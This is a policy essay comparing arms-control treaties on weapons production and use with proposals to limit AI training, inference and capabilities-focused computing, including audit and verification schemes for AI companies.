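# Limiting production or limiting use: what arms control suggests about limits on AI training and AI inference

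## What arms agreements limit, and what training and inference are

Arms control limits weapons by agreement between states. Agreements can restrict how many weapons a state may build or keep, whether it may test them, or when it may fire them. Governments could similarly limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting *training*, the computation that creates an AI model, or *inference*, the computation that runs a trained model to answer questions, write software or do other work. States have a century of experience with limits on both the production and the use of weapons, and some of it may carry over to AI.

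The choice became a practical one in 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists among the signers Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; the software developer Simon Willison later gave the number of signatures as 1,324. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI without stopping the use of existing AI. The signers do not ask any company to slow down now, and they mention neither training nor inference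 in their request. China is the obvious difficulty. "We can't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Nolan reports that some experts favour a deal modelled on nuclear arms control, with verification and mutual constraint. To negotiate such a deal, the US and China would have to settle exactly what each side must stop doing.

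### The stages of a weapon's life

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) defines arms control as agreements to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons. Most treaties call fielding "deployment", and employment means use in war. Testing, stockpiling and transfer to another state are worth adding to the list, because entire treaties deal with them.

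A nuclear weapon can pass through all eight stages. In research, scientists work out the physics of a chain reaction. In development, engineers design a warhead, and in testing they explode a prototype to see whether it works. Production means making enriched uranium or plutonium and assembling warheads in quantity. A warhead in storage is part of the stockpile, and it is deployed once it is mounted on a missile ready to fire. Its owner might transfer it to an ally, or use it by detonating it in war.

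A production limit sets how much of a weapon or its material a state may make, and a stockpile limit sets how much it may hold at one time. A deployment limit sets how many weapons a state may have ready for use. A use limit restricts when or how a state may use a weapon, regardless of what it holds.

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre and Lamberth sort agreements into four types by how early in a weapon's life they apply. Nonproliferation regimes come first and aim to keep states from getting the underlying technology. Bans leave the technology accessible but prohibit developing, producing or stockpiling the weapon. Arms-limitation treaties permit production but cap how many weapons a state may have in peacetime. Their example is New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces. Rules on use in war come last, and may restrict a weapon's use or forbid it entirely.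 The table below classifies eight agreements by stage and type and gives the year each was signed.

| Agreement | Stages restricted | Stages left open | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Production, stockpile (total tonnage) and transfer of warships | Deployment, use | Arms limitation |
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Use in war of chemical and biological weapons | Every earlier stage | Rule on use |
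| Non-Proliferation Treaty, NPT (1968) | Production and acquisition by states without nuclear weapons; transfer | Production, deployment and use by the recognised nuclear-weapon states | Nonproliferation |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer; use by implication | Research | Ban |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer, use | Research | Ban |
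| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Testing of nuclear weapons | Production, stockpiling, deployment, use | None of the four |
| Ottawa landmine treaty (1997) | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer, use | Research | Ban |
| New START (2010) | Deployment; stockpile of launchers | Production, use | Arms limitation |

None of the eight agreements forbids research as such. The list of prohibited acts in US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty* starts with development. Article IV of the NPT, in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), protects a right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A treaty can also rule out use without listing it. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, that convention "effectively" prohibits use, although the summary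 of its first article lists only developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining. The Geneva Protocol already covered use, and the wording in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925) covers only that.

A few rows fit their type only loosely. Under the Washington treaty, which Foreign Relations of the United States prints as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the five naval powers agreed to abandon their building programmes for capital ships, the largest warships, and to build only replacements. This is much stricter than permitting production and capping the total. The test ban fits none of the four types, and Scharre and Lamberth label it separately as "restricted testing" in their longer list of cases. Even a total ban may allow a small exception. The landmine treaty, in UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*,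 lets states keep the minimum number of mines needed for work and training in detection and clearance.

Diplomats were arguing about limits on production and use before any of these treaties existed. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes a commission of military officers who advised the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, on poison gas in 1920. The officers held that limits on peacetime production would not restrict the use of gas in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. That year the French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, and that manufacture would be harder to prevent for gas than for guns. Many of the chemicals had commercial uses. The two positions are compatible, and if both are right, a limit on production is necessary to prevent use but not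 sufficient.

Scharre and Lamberth's list of cases gives some reason to think that the stage at which a limit applies affects whether it lasts. Three of the cases are rules that regulated the use of a weapon without banning it. The rules on submarine warfare collapsed in wartime, the 1980 rules on landmines were unsuccessful, and the 1980 rules on incendiary weapons had mixed results. Outright bans on use, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, did better. Limits on quantity have a varied record. The naval treaties were short-lived and the limit on conventional forces in Europe collapsed, but the series of US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear treaties that ended with New START succeeded. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complicated rules are easier to keep in peacetime, when limits on production, stockpiles and deployment apply, than in war. The nuclear treaties also needed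 only two parties.

This evidence is thin because the two writers judged success themselves, there are few cases of each type, and the weapons differ in military value, which they consider the most important influence on whether states want a limit. States could easily give up blinding lasers but not submarines, so a rule on another stage of the submarines' life cycle might have failed too.

### Training, weights and inference

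A large language model, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called *weights*, which a developer stores as a file. Training is the computation that sets the values of these weights.

A small model might have one billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up two gigabytes, which fits easily on a phone. The weights start out random. In *pretraining*, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the developer runs text through the model, perhaps 20 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. After enough of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

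The usual measure of such work is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as a single addition or multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token: two to compute the guess and four to work out how to correct the weights. For the small model that gives

6 × 1 billion weights × 20 billion tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

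A pretrained model is good at continuing text but rather bad at following instructions. *Post-training* is further training to improve or change what a model does. The developer may train the model on examples of good answers or use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

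Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. The weights stay fixed, so no computation goes to correcting them, which leaves about two FLOP per weight per token. A reply of 500 tokens from the small model takes roughly 10¹² FLOP, so pretraining took as much arithmetic as 120 million replies. A service with a million users who each ask for ten replies a day would reach that total in 12 days, and from then on its inference would have used more computation than pretraining did.

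Inference can also be divided by who the outputs are for. *Serving* is inference for outside users or customers. *Internal inference* is inference that a developer runs for its own purposes, such as writing code for its research or producing data to train its next model. The computation is the same in both cases, but some proposals already depend on the distinction. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out options for US regulation, includes a rule that companies spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70 percent, on inference for external customers. Such a rule would let companies keep their revenue while taking computing power away from the development of new models.

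### The parallel between weapons and models

The parallel being tested is that training a model resembles producing a weapon, because it creates a capable model, and serving the model resembles using the weapon, because it puts the model to work. If the parallel holds, a cap on the total FLOP of a training run is a kind of production limit, and a rule about which customers may run a model, or for which tasks, is a kind of use limit. If we stretch the comparison, weights on a disk are something like a stockpile, and sending them to another company or country is something like a transfer. The word "deployment" can be confusing here, because AI companies use it to mean making a model available to users, which in arms-control terms is already close to use.

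Scharre and Lamberth write about military applications of AI and did not design their typology to compare limits on training with limits on inference. They liken AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a discrete weapon such as the submarine. This matters here because using a weapon causes the harm that arms control tries to prevent or contain, whereas most use of an AI model is the ordinary benefit people pay for. In this respect, serving a model is closer to the civilian use of nuclear energy, which the NPT protects, than to firing a shell.

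Reinforcement learning poses another difficulty because it is a form of training that includes inference. Suppose the developer of the small model gives it 10,000 mathematics problems and has it write 16 attempts at each. If every attempt is 1,000 tokens long, the model writes 160 million tokens. Engineers call these attempts *rollouts*, and producing them is inference, since the weights stay fixed while the model writes. Afterwards, a grader checks the answers and the training program adjusts the weights. By the rule of thumb above, writing the attempts takes two FLOP per weight per token and learning from them takes six, so a quarter of the arithmetic in this round of training is inference. If the developer trains on only the best tenth of the attempts, the share rises to about three quarters.

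AI Futures Project points out that an outside company could run the rollouts as a customer and send the graded results back to the developer. The same computation would then both serve a customer and form a step in training the next model.

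## Bans on use alone

Under a ban on use alone, a state breaks the rule only when it attacks someone with the weapon. A ban on possession makes the stored weapon illegal too, so other states may have years to discover a breach before the weapon hurts anyone. Applied to AI, a ban on use would let a government train any model it liked but forbid it to use those models for certain tasks, such as deciding when to launch a missile. The US and China have agreed on little about AI so far, and most of what they have agreed on takes this form.

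### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol bans its parties from using poisonous gases and similar liquids, materials or devices in war, and extends the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare" (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other*, 1925). The parties are bound only toward one another, or "as between themselves".

The Protocol grew out of a US proposal, made at a conference on the arms trade in Geneva in May 1925, to ban the export of poison gas. Zanders recounts two objections. Delegates had no good way to distinguish gases meant for war from the same chemicals in industrial use, and countries without a chemical industry pointed out that an export ban would leave them with no gas while their better-equipped neighbours went on making their own. The conference's military committee agreed almost unanimously that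 a ban on trade was worth little unless states also gave up chemical warfare. The US then suggested reusing a clause against gas warfare from a 1922 treaty that had never come into force because France refused to ratify it, and the delegates signed that clause as a separate protocol. They settled on banning use partly because a limit at an earlier stage would have hurt civilian trade and favoured the states that were already ahead. Both obstacles have counterparts in AI, where the same chips serve civilian and military customers and only a few countries can train the most capable models.

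The Protocol left research on gas, its manufacture and its storage legal, along with some uses. The parties made their promise only to one another, so it did not protect colonies, insurgent groups or states that had not joined. Many governments narrowed the Protocol further when they joined, by declaring that it would no longer bind them towards any country that used gas first or whose allies did. Britain, France and the Soviet Union were among them, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). NTI's *Geneva Protocol* concludes that these reservations turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement. Such an agreement gives states a reason to keep stockpiles, because being ready to retaliate with gas discourages a gas attack.

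In the Second World War, the main armies did not use gas on the battlefields of Europe, although many expected them to. *Norms and Deterrence*, by Price and Tannenwald, sets out three reasons on which historians broadly agree: each side warned the other that it would retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. President Roosevelt gave such a warning in June 1943, when he promised the US would use gas only if its enemies did so first.

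Scholars disagree about how much of this was due to the Protocol. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, gives mostly practical reasons for Germany's restraint. Many of its newest agents were not available in a form it could deliver, raw materials were running short, and conventional warfare was going well. Its armed forces also feared Allied retaliation. Price and Tannenwald reply, in effect, that the armies' lack of preparation itself needs explaining. In their view, legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon before the war. They also note that the US did not use gas in the Pacific against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels, even though it would have been very effective and, by their account, there was no threat of retaliation. This is good evidence that fear was not the only restraint. If they are also right about why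 armies were unprepared, a rule on use had indirectly held back production.

The Protocol failed in other wars. Italy was a party to it when it used gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which had no gas of its own. *Chemical Warfare In The Iran-Iraq War 1980-1988* (Robinson and Goldblat, 1984) notes that Iran and Iraq had both joined by 1931. But UN specialists reported in 1986 that Iraqi forces were using chemical weapons against Iranian troops, and in May 1988 *Security Council resolution 612 (1988)* found that the use of chemical weapons had become more intensive. Iraq did not admit using them until the last year of the war. Even then, Price and Tannenwald report, its leaders professed support for the general rule and claimed a right to defend their territory.

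Iraq's penalty for using chemical weapons was light. In August 1988, *Security Council resolution 620 (1988)* condemned their use in the Iran-Iraq war without naming Iraq as the user. The Council committed to considering measures if anyone used them again, and called on all states to tighten controls on exports of the chemicals used to make them. The delegates in Geneva had given up on limiting exports in 1925, but the Council now turned to export controls to strengthen the ban on use.

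The threat of retaliation seems to have done more than law to make states follow such rules. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study in which the political scientist James Morrow examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did the same, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". A threat of retaliation protects only states that can carry it out, so it did not protect Ethiopia.

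States went on to ban possession of biological weapons in 1972 and of chemical weapons in 1993. Zanders stresses that the parties to these two conventions promised "never under any circumstances" to possess these weapons, so a breach by one state does not release the others. A state that may not own gas has little use for a right to retaliate with it, and most parties have withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol. NTI still lists China and the US among those that have not. Zanders judges that the ban on use helped bring about the bans on possession because it had made these weapons illegitimate decades earlier.

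### Landmines

States moved from rules on use to a ban on possession much faster with landmines. The rules on use are in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. In 1996 its members strengthened the protocol on mines, with broader rules on where and how armies could lay them and on marking and monitoring minefields, but armies could still own and lay mines. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) explains that the members decide by consensus, so the rules can go no further than the most reluctant government will accept. Governments and campaigners who wanted stricter limits therefore negotiated elsewhere, and in 1997 they produced the Ottawa treaty, a full ban that came into force in 1999.

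Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all worried about Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the Ottawa landmine ban, and the last of these withdrawals took effect in early 2026. Lamberth and Scharre had counted the treaty among the successful bans in 2023, before any of this happened. The Lieber Institute argues that such rules stay fragile when armies consider the weapon useful and have already built it into their defence plans.

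A ban on possession, like a ban on use, can evidently collapse when a government decides that it needs the weapon. But a government that has only promised not to lay its mines can start laying them overnight, while one that has destroyed them must give notice, leave the treaty and then make or buy new ones, and its neighbours can watch it do so.

### Blinding lasers and the argument from capability

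The history of gas and landmines supports Viviani's 1920 argument that a ban on use will not work without a ban on manufacture. On this view, a ban on use alone will fail when it is needed, because governments still have the weapon. A government can easily keep its promise in peacetime, but one that is losing a war will weigh the penalty for breaking it against defeat, and Iraq's penalty for using gas was small. The government's enemies can foresee this and keep stocks of their own, so both sides remain able to use the weapon at short notice.

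Blinding lasers are the best test of the argument, because states banned their use but not their production. The protocol of October 1995 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. States also may not transfer such weapons to anyone. Armies may keep their other lasers, which measure distances and mark targets, and blinding someone incidentally with one of these does not breach the protocol.

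Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, explains in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) why the protocol does not ban production. Ten states wanted a production ban, but four objected that it would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The chairman agreed that verification would require intrusive inspections. The states did agree to ban transfer, after Austria warned that a member could otherwise supply the weapon to a state outside the protocol, which might well use it. FAS notes that the protocol still has no system for checking compliance.

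At least two portable lasers were on sale or close to production in 1995. Norinco, a Chinese arms company, was advertising one that spring as a way to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy another, mounted on a rifle, which could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. The Pentagon cancelled the American programme in October 1995, during the negotiations, and Doswald-Beck saw signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser too. The protocol did not require either of them to stop production. Lamberth and Scharre judged in 2023 that the ban had so far been successful.

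This case only partly supports the argument from capability. The ability to blind did remain, in a sense. Armies have plenty of rangefinders that can damage an eye, and Britain worried during the talks that a strict rule would force it to restrict their normal use. But armies have not taken to blinding people with them, and the specialised weapons largely disappeared before any army came to depend on them. A state that has given up the only use of a weapon has little reason to pay for it, so in this case the ban on use had much the same effect as a ban on production.

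This was an easy test, though. Armies have many other ways to put enemy soldiers out of action, so no government has had to choose between blinding its enemies and losing a war. The ban also came early. Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban a weapon before armies rely on it, and the Lieber Institute draws the same lesson from lasers and landmines. We can't tell from one case whether the timing mattered more than the low military value. The evidence that the ban has held is that nobody is known to have broken it, and without inspections nobody can rule out a secret stock.

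The argument from capability is therefore too strong. The capability that states keep under a ban on use is dangerous when the weapon would help win a war and the other side cannot retaliate with the same kind of weapon. When the weapon offers little military advantage, a ban on use can last for decades.

### What governments have agreed about AI

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen two years later, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement seems to have been oral, since Voice of America reported that month that it appeared in no written statement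 from the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The Lima statement looks more like the laser protocol than the Shenzhen agreement does. The Lima statement concerns a single decision, and neither government is likely to gain much by letting a machine make it. The Shenzhen agreement covers every military decision that involves AI, and governments have an incentive to cheat on it because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

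The wording also matters. In the laser talks, the American, French and British delegates understood "specifically designed" differently, and the ICRC pressed them to write the meaning into the text. Nobody has done this for "involved". On 28 February 2026, a US missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, where the Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) says the likely cause was an AI targeting system that had processed old data and still classified the school as a military compound. By this account, people were involved in the decision but deferred to the system, so a rule requiring only human involvement would have permitted the strike.

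Wan and colleagues also find that nearly 40 percent of 128 arms agreements since 1817 have no form of oversight, so this case is not unusual. The lack of oversight may matter more for AI than it did for gas. UN specialists could tell what had injured the casualties in Iran by examining them, but a missile does the same damage whether an officer or a model chose the target.

A ban on use would also limit AI less than it limited blinding lasers. The rifle-mounted laser lost much of its purpose once the US had decided never to blind anyone with it. But an army may use the same AI model to choose targets, plan supply routes or read satellite images, and if it stops using the model to choose targets, it will still want it for the other tasks. It will keep training and running such models, much as armies kept their laser rangefinders, and the ban can govern only what it does with them.

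Neither agreement limits training models or using AI to develop more capable AI, which the signers of the July letter want governments to be able to slow down.

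## Permitted purposes as the dividing line

A treaty that bans possession of a weapon has to deal with materials that people need for other things. Factories use poisonous chemicals to make plastics and medicines, and a laboratory cannot test a vaccine without growing the germ. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, the same substance can be legal for one purpose and a banned weapon for another. Governments that wanted to slow AI research and leave other uses of AI alone would have a similar problem, because both use the same chips. Several proposals for AI therefore draw a line by purpose too.

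### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose text is in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, counts certain munitions and equipment as chemical weapons, but paragraph 1(a) covers chemicals, starting with all "toxic chemicals and their precursors". A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, and a precursor is any chemical that takes part in making one. The paragraph exempts chemicals "intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", but only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

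Paragraph 9 lists the purposes that the convention does not prohibit: peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as burning a poisonous liquid as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. Police may therefore use tear gas on a crowd, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

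Under what lawyers call the *general purpose criterion*, a toxic chemical or biological agent is a weapon unless it is meant for a peaceful or otherwise permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention contains an earlier and shorter version. Article I, in the text from NTI, bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. This clause requires a government to be able to justify what it holds, and does not mention intention.

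Under both conventions the criterion covers substances that nobody has listed or even invented. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a blog post on the chemical convention, explains that every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is for a permitted purpose. The convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, set out what governments must report and where inspectors go, and the annex that contains them expressly states that they do not define chemical weapons. The Novichok nerve agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 was therefore a chemical weapon, although it was on none of the schedules at the time. According to The Trench, Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the criterion, which would favour anyone who holds an unlisted agent.

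Inspectors could do little with a test of intent alone, because they cannot observe intent and any factory manager can claim a peaceful one. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the Indian authority for the convention, describes the words about types and quantities as an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent element. Inspectors can check types and quantities without knowing what the manager intended. For example, thiodiglycol is an ingredient of some inks and is also one step away from mustard gas. Suppose a factory declares that it makes thiodiglycol for ink, and its customers buy 50 tonnes a year. If inspectors find that it makes 500 tonnes, the quantity does not fit the declared purpose. If they find mustard gas, the type does not fit, because mustard gas is not used in ink.

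### Chlorine

The objective test is weak when a chemical has enormous peaceful use. Industry makes chlorine for water treatment, plastics and many other purposes, but armies have also used it as a weapon. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, dates modern chemical warfare to 22 April 1915, when German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine against Allied lines near Ypres in Belgium. The Trench puts world production today at more than 55 million tonnes a year. At that rate, industry makes 160 tonnes about every minute and a half.

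No inspector could find such a small diversion by comparing quantities with purposes, and according to The Trench, any inspection scheme for chlorine is impossible at these volumes. The convention's negotiators left chlorine off the schedules. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, none of them believed that anyone would choose it as a weapon again, but in 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, was investigating its use in an attack on the Syrian town of Douma.

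OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* confirms that any chemical intended for use as a weapon legally counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is listed. But investigators will often find evidence of that intent only in a filled munition or among the casualties, so for chlorine a ban on possession works much like a ban on use. Earlier protection has to come from national measures, and OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* suggests reporting requirements, codes of practice and export controls for chemicals that someone might divert.

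### Defensive biology and the Soviet programme

Biologists who work on protection handle the same organisms as weapon makers and sometimes do the same experiments. To learn whether a vaccine works against an airborne germ, they have to expose animals to the germ through the air. They need only small samples, but microbes multiply, so a small sample is also enough to grow a stockpile. Quantity is therefore weaker evidence of purpose in biology than in chemistry, and outsiders have to know something about the work itself.

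The Biological Weapons Convention included no way to check compliance. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg told a committee of the US Congress, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), that Britain's draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the US and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final text. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme.

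Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which FAS's *Biopreparat* describes as a civilian pharmaceutical and vaccine company that served as a cover. The Soviet government founded it in 1973. It had some 40 research and production facilities. About half its staff developed new weapons, while the rest worked on cures and antidotes. The government could therefore have truthfully cited medical work as a purpose of Biopreparat without mentioning the weapons.

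The programme as a whole was a clear violation. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested and proved 13 agents and the means to deliver them. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. If inspectors had found such a stock, it would have failed the types-and-quantities test at once, because no vaccine programme needs thousands of tons of agent.

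Even with full access, inspectors might not have found evidence of a breach, because a standby factory need not hold any stock. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers agents and the equipment for delivering them, and an idle fermentation tank that could also make vaccine is neither. In discussions that began in November 1986, Soviet officials proposed destroying the stockpiles and keeping the rest of the programme, which would have left inspectors with much less to find. The Chemical Weapons Convention, finished two decades after the biological one, goes further by requiring states to destroy their production facilities as well as their weapons.

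Western governments learned the truth mainly from people who left. The director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied to them that it existed. Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted its existence under American pressure in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force. Russia agreed that September to open its military biological sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three military laboratories had still not been opened when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

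By contrast, American and European governments paid to convert the civilian sites, which belonged to Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, and this gave them enough access to be sure that the work there had become legitimate. The same criterion applied to both sets of sites, but outsiders could tell whether a site met it only where they could go in.

A government that has stopped has the same difficulty proving it. The US ended its offensive programme in 1969, but for more than a year afterwards American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviets that it secretly continued. Leitenberg concludes that this did not influence the Soviet decision to break the convention. Still, Soviet intelligence could never locate the nonexistent programme, and the convention provided for no inspections that could have ruled it out. UNODA now counts 189 parties to the convention, so checking compliance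 has been a bigger problem than getting states to accept the rule.

### Permitted purposes for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop developers from building superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that limits training runs by size and makes exceptions based on purpose. *Article IV* bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. States must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before they begin, hand over the training code, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. Smaller runs need no approval. The billion-weight model described earlier took 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to pretrain, about one-eightieth of the reporting threshold.

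The draft treaty's Executive Council may vote by a two-thirds majority to authorise carve-outs for "safety evaluations, self‑driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that the agency's head deems safe. A carve-out can let a developer exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or it can give runs in the reporting range a presumption of approval. This is much stricter than the chemical convention, which does not require an international vote before a waterworks can buy chlorine.

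The three examples would not be equally easy to supervise. A model trained only on driving footage is clearly for driving, much as mustard gas is clearly a weapon, and inspectors with access to the code and data could confirm it. Medical technology is harder to supervise because, although a program that predicts the shapes of proteins has a narrow use, a medical adviser might be a general language model that could also write software. Unlike the chlorine that a waterworks uses up, a trained model remains available for other work. Safety evaluations are most like defensive biology, because a developer may train a model to be better at a dangerous task to find out how much damage it could do.

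In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose classifying all of an AI company's computing by purpose. Each company would log its computing, sort it into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The main division is between "capabilities" and "non-capabilities" work. Capabilities work is any computing that helps make AI more capable, including experiments on algorithms, producing or filtering data, training stronger models, and internal inference that supports any of these. This division differs from the one between training and inference, so a rollout for the next model counts as capabilities work even though it is inference, and a small training run for a safety study may not count.

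In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrations, a company that uses about two-thirds of its computing for capabilities cuts that share to a fifth and shifts most of the freed computing to customers. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, they roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year.

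Dean and Larsen admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use computing labelled as non-capabilities work to make AI much more capable. Auditors could test this by checking something like types and quantities, using a log of each research job's code, datasets, chip-hours and any AI agents it started. Companies would also publish descriptions of a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Misclassification is still among the forms of cheating that worry Dean and Larsen most, partly because it can happen without deliberate deception.

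Small errors are easier to tolerate here than in chemistry. Dean and Larsen think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were under heavy pressure to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company under a 15 percent cap might actually be spending 21 percent on capabilities, which would weaken the slowdown without ending it. A 6 percent error in accounting for the world's chlorine would be over three million tonnes, about 20,000 times the amount released at Ypres.

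All this assumes that auditors can see all the chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could do forbidden work on computers outside the auditors' view, so auditors must check that no such computers exist as well as how the company uses the rest. Even a perfect definition would not help with a hidden data centre, just as it would not have helped with the closed Russian laboratories. Companies have begun to disclose some of the information that auditors would need. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing, and the company plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures.

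### Research that serves both purposes

A more basic objection is that one experiment can serve both safety and capability. Training a model to notice its own mistakes so that it stops making false claims will probably make it better at programming too. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two in this way, and thinks a regulator, who knows less than the company, would find it very hard to separate them. Chemicals are easier to separate by purpose, because a tonne of chlorine that goes into drinking water cannot also go into shells, while a company can use the result of one experiment in a safety report and in its next model.

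Dean and Larsen would count all mixed work as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take the same approach. They consider a perfect test impossible and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let useful capabilities work go uncounted. Like the chemical convention, this approach treats doubtful cases as restricted, but an experiment without a permitted purpose only uses up part of the company's allowance, whereas a chemical without one is an illegal weapon.

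The drawback is that useful safety research would then compete with capabilities research for the same small allowance. A company might respond by doing only the safety work that doesn't help its products. Westover and Sheffield also suggest that, if their definition proves hard to apply, regulators could stop exempting narrow safety work. The rule would then barely distinguish research by purpose, and would come close to a limit on the computing a company may use for research of any kind.

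The overlap between safety and capability research may also affect when a company should commit computing to safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how an AI company divides its computing. Gan finds that the company loses little by committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, "unless safety work also advances capability". If most research does advance both, that exception may usually apply.

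AI Futures Project proposes to avoid judging purpose. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety research and publish the code and results, and auditors would mainly check that they had published them. A company could still use this share for capabilities research, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the benefit for free. This would greatly reduce the incentive to cheat, though safety research would still produce some capability gains. In its projections, AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25 percent of computing on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending an extra 5 percent on them directly. The companies in that scenario spend only 5 percent directly, so the side effects of safety work would double the effective share spent on capabilities.

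Full publication could also make the research worse. A company would hesitate to run safety experiments on its production code if it had to show that code to competitors, and experiments on other code might reveal less about the models it uses. AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a share of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies could withhold some code with prior approval, for example if it would reveal a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors for further redactions. If this produced safety results without much capability progress, the share would rise to perhaps 25 percent.

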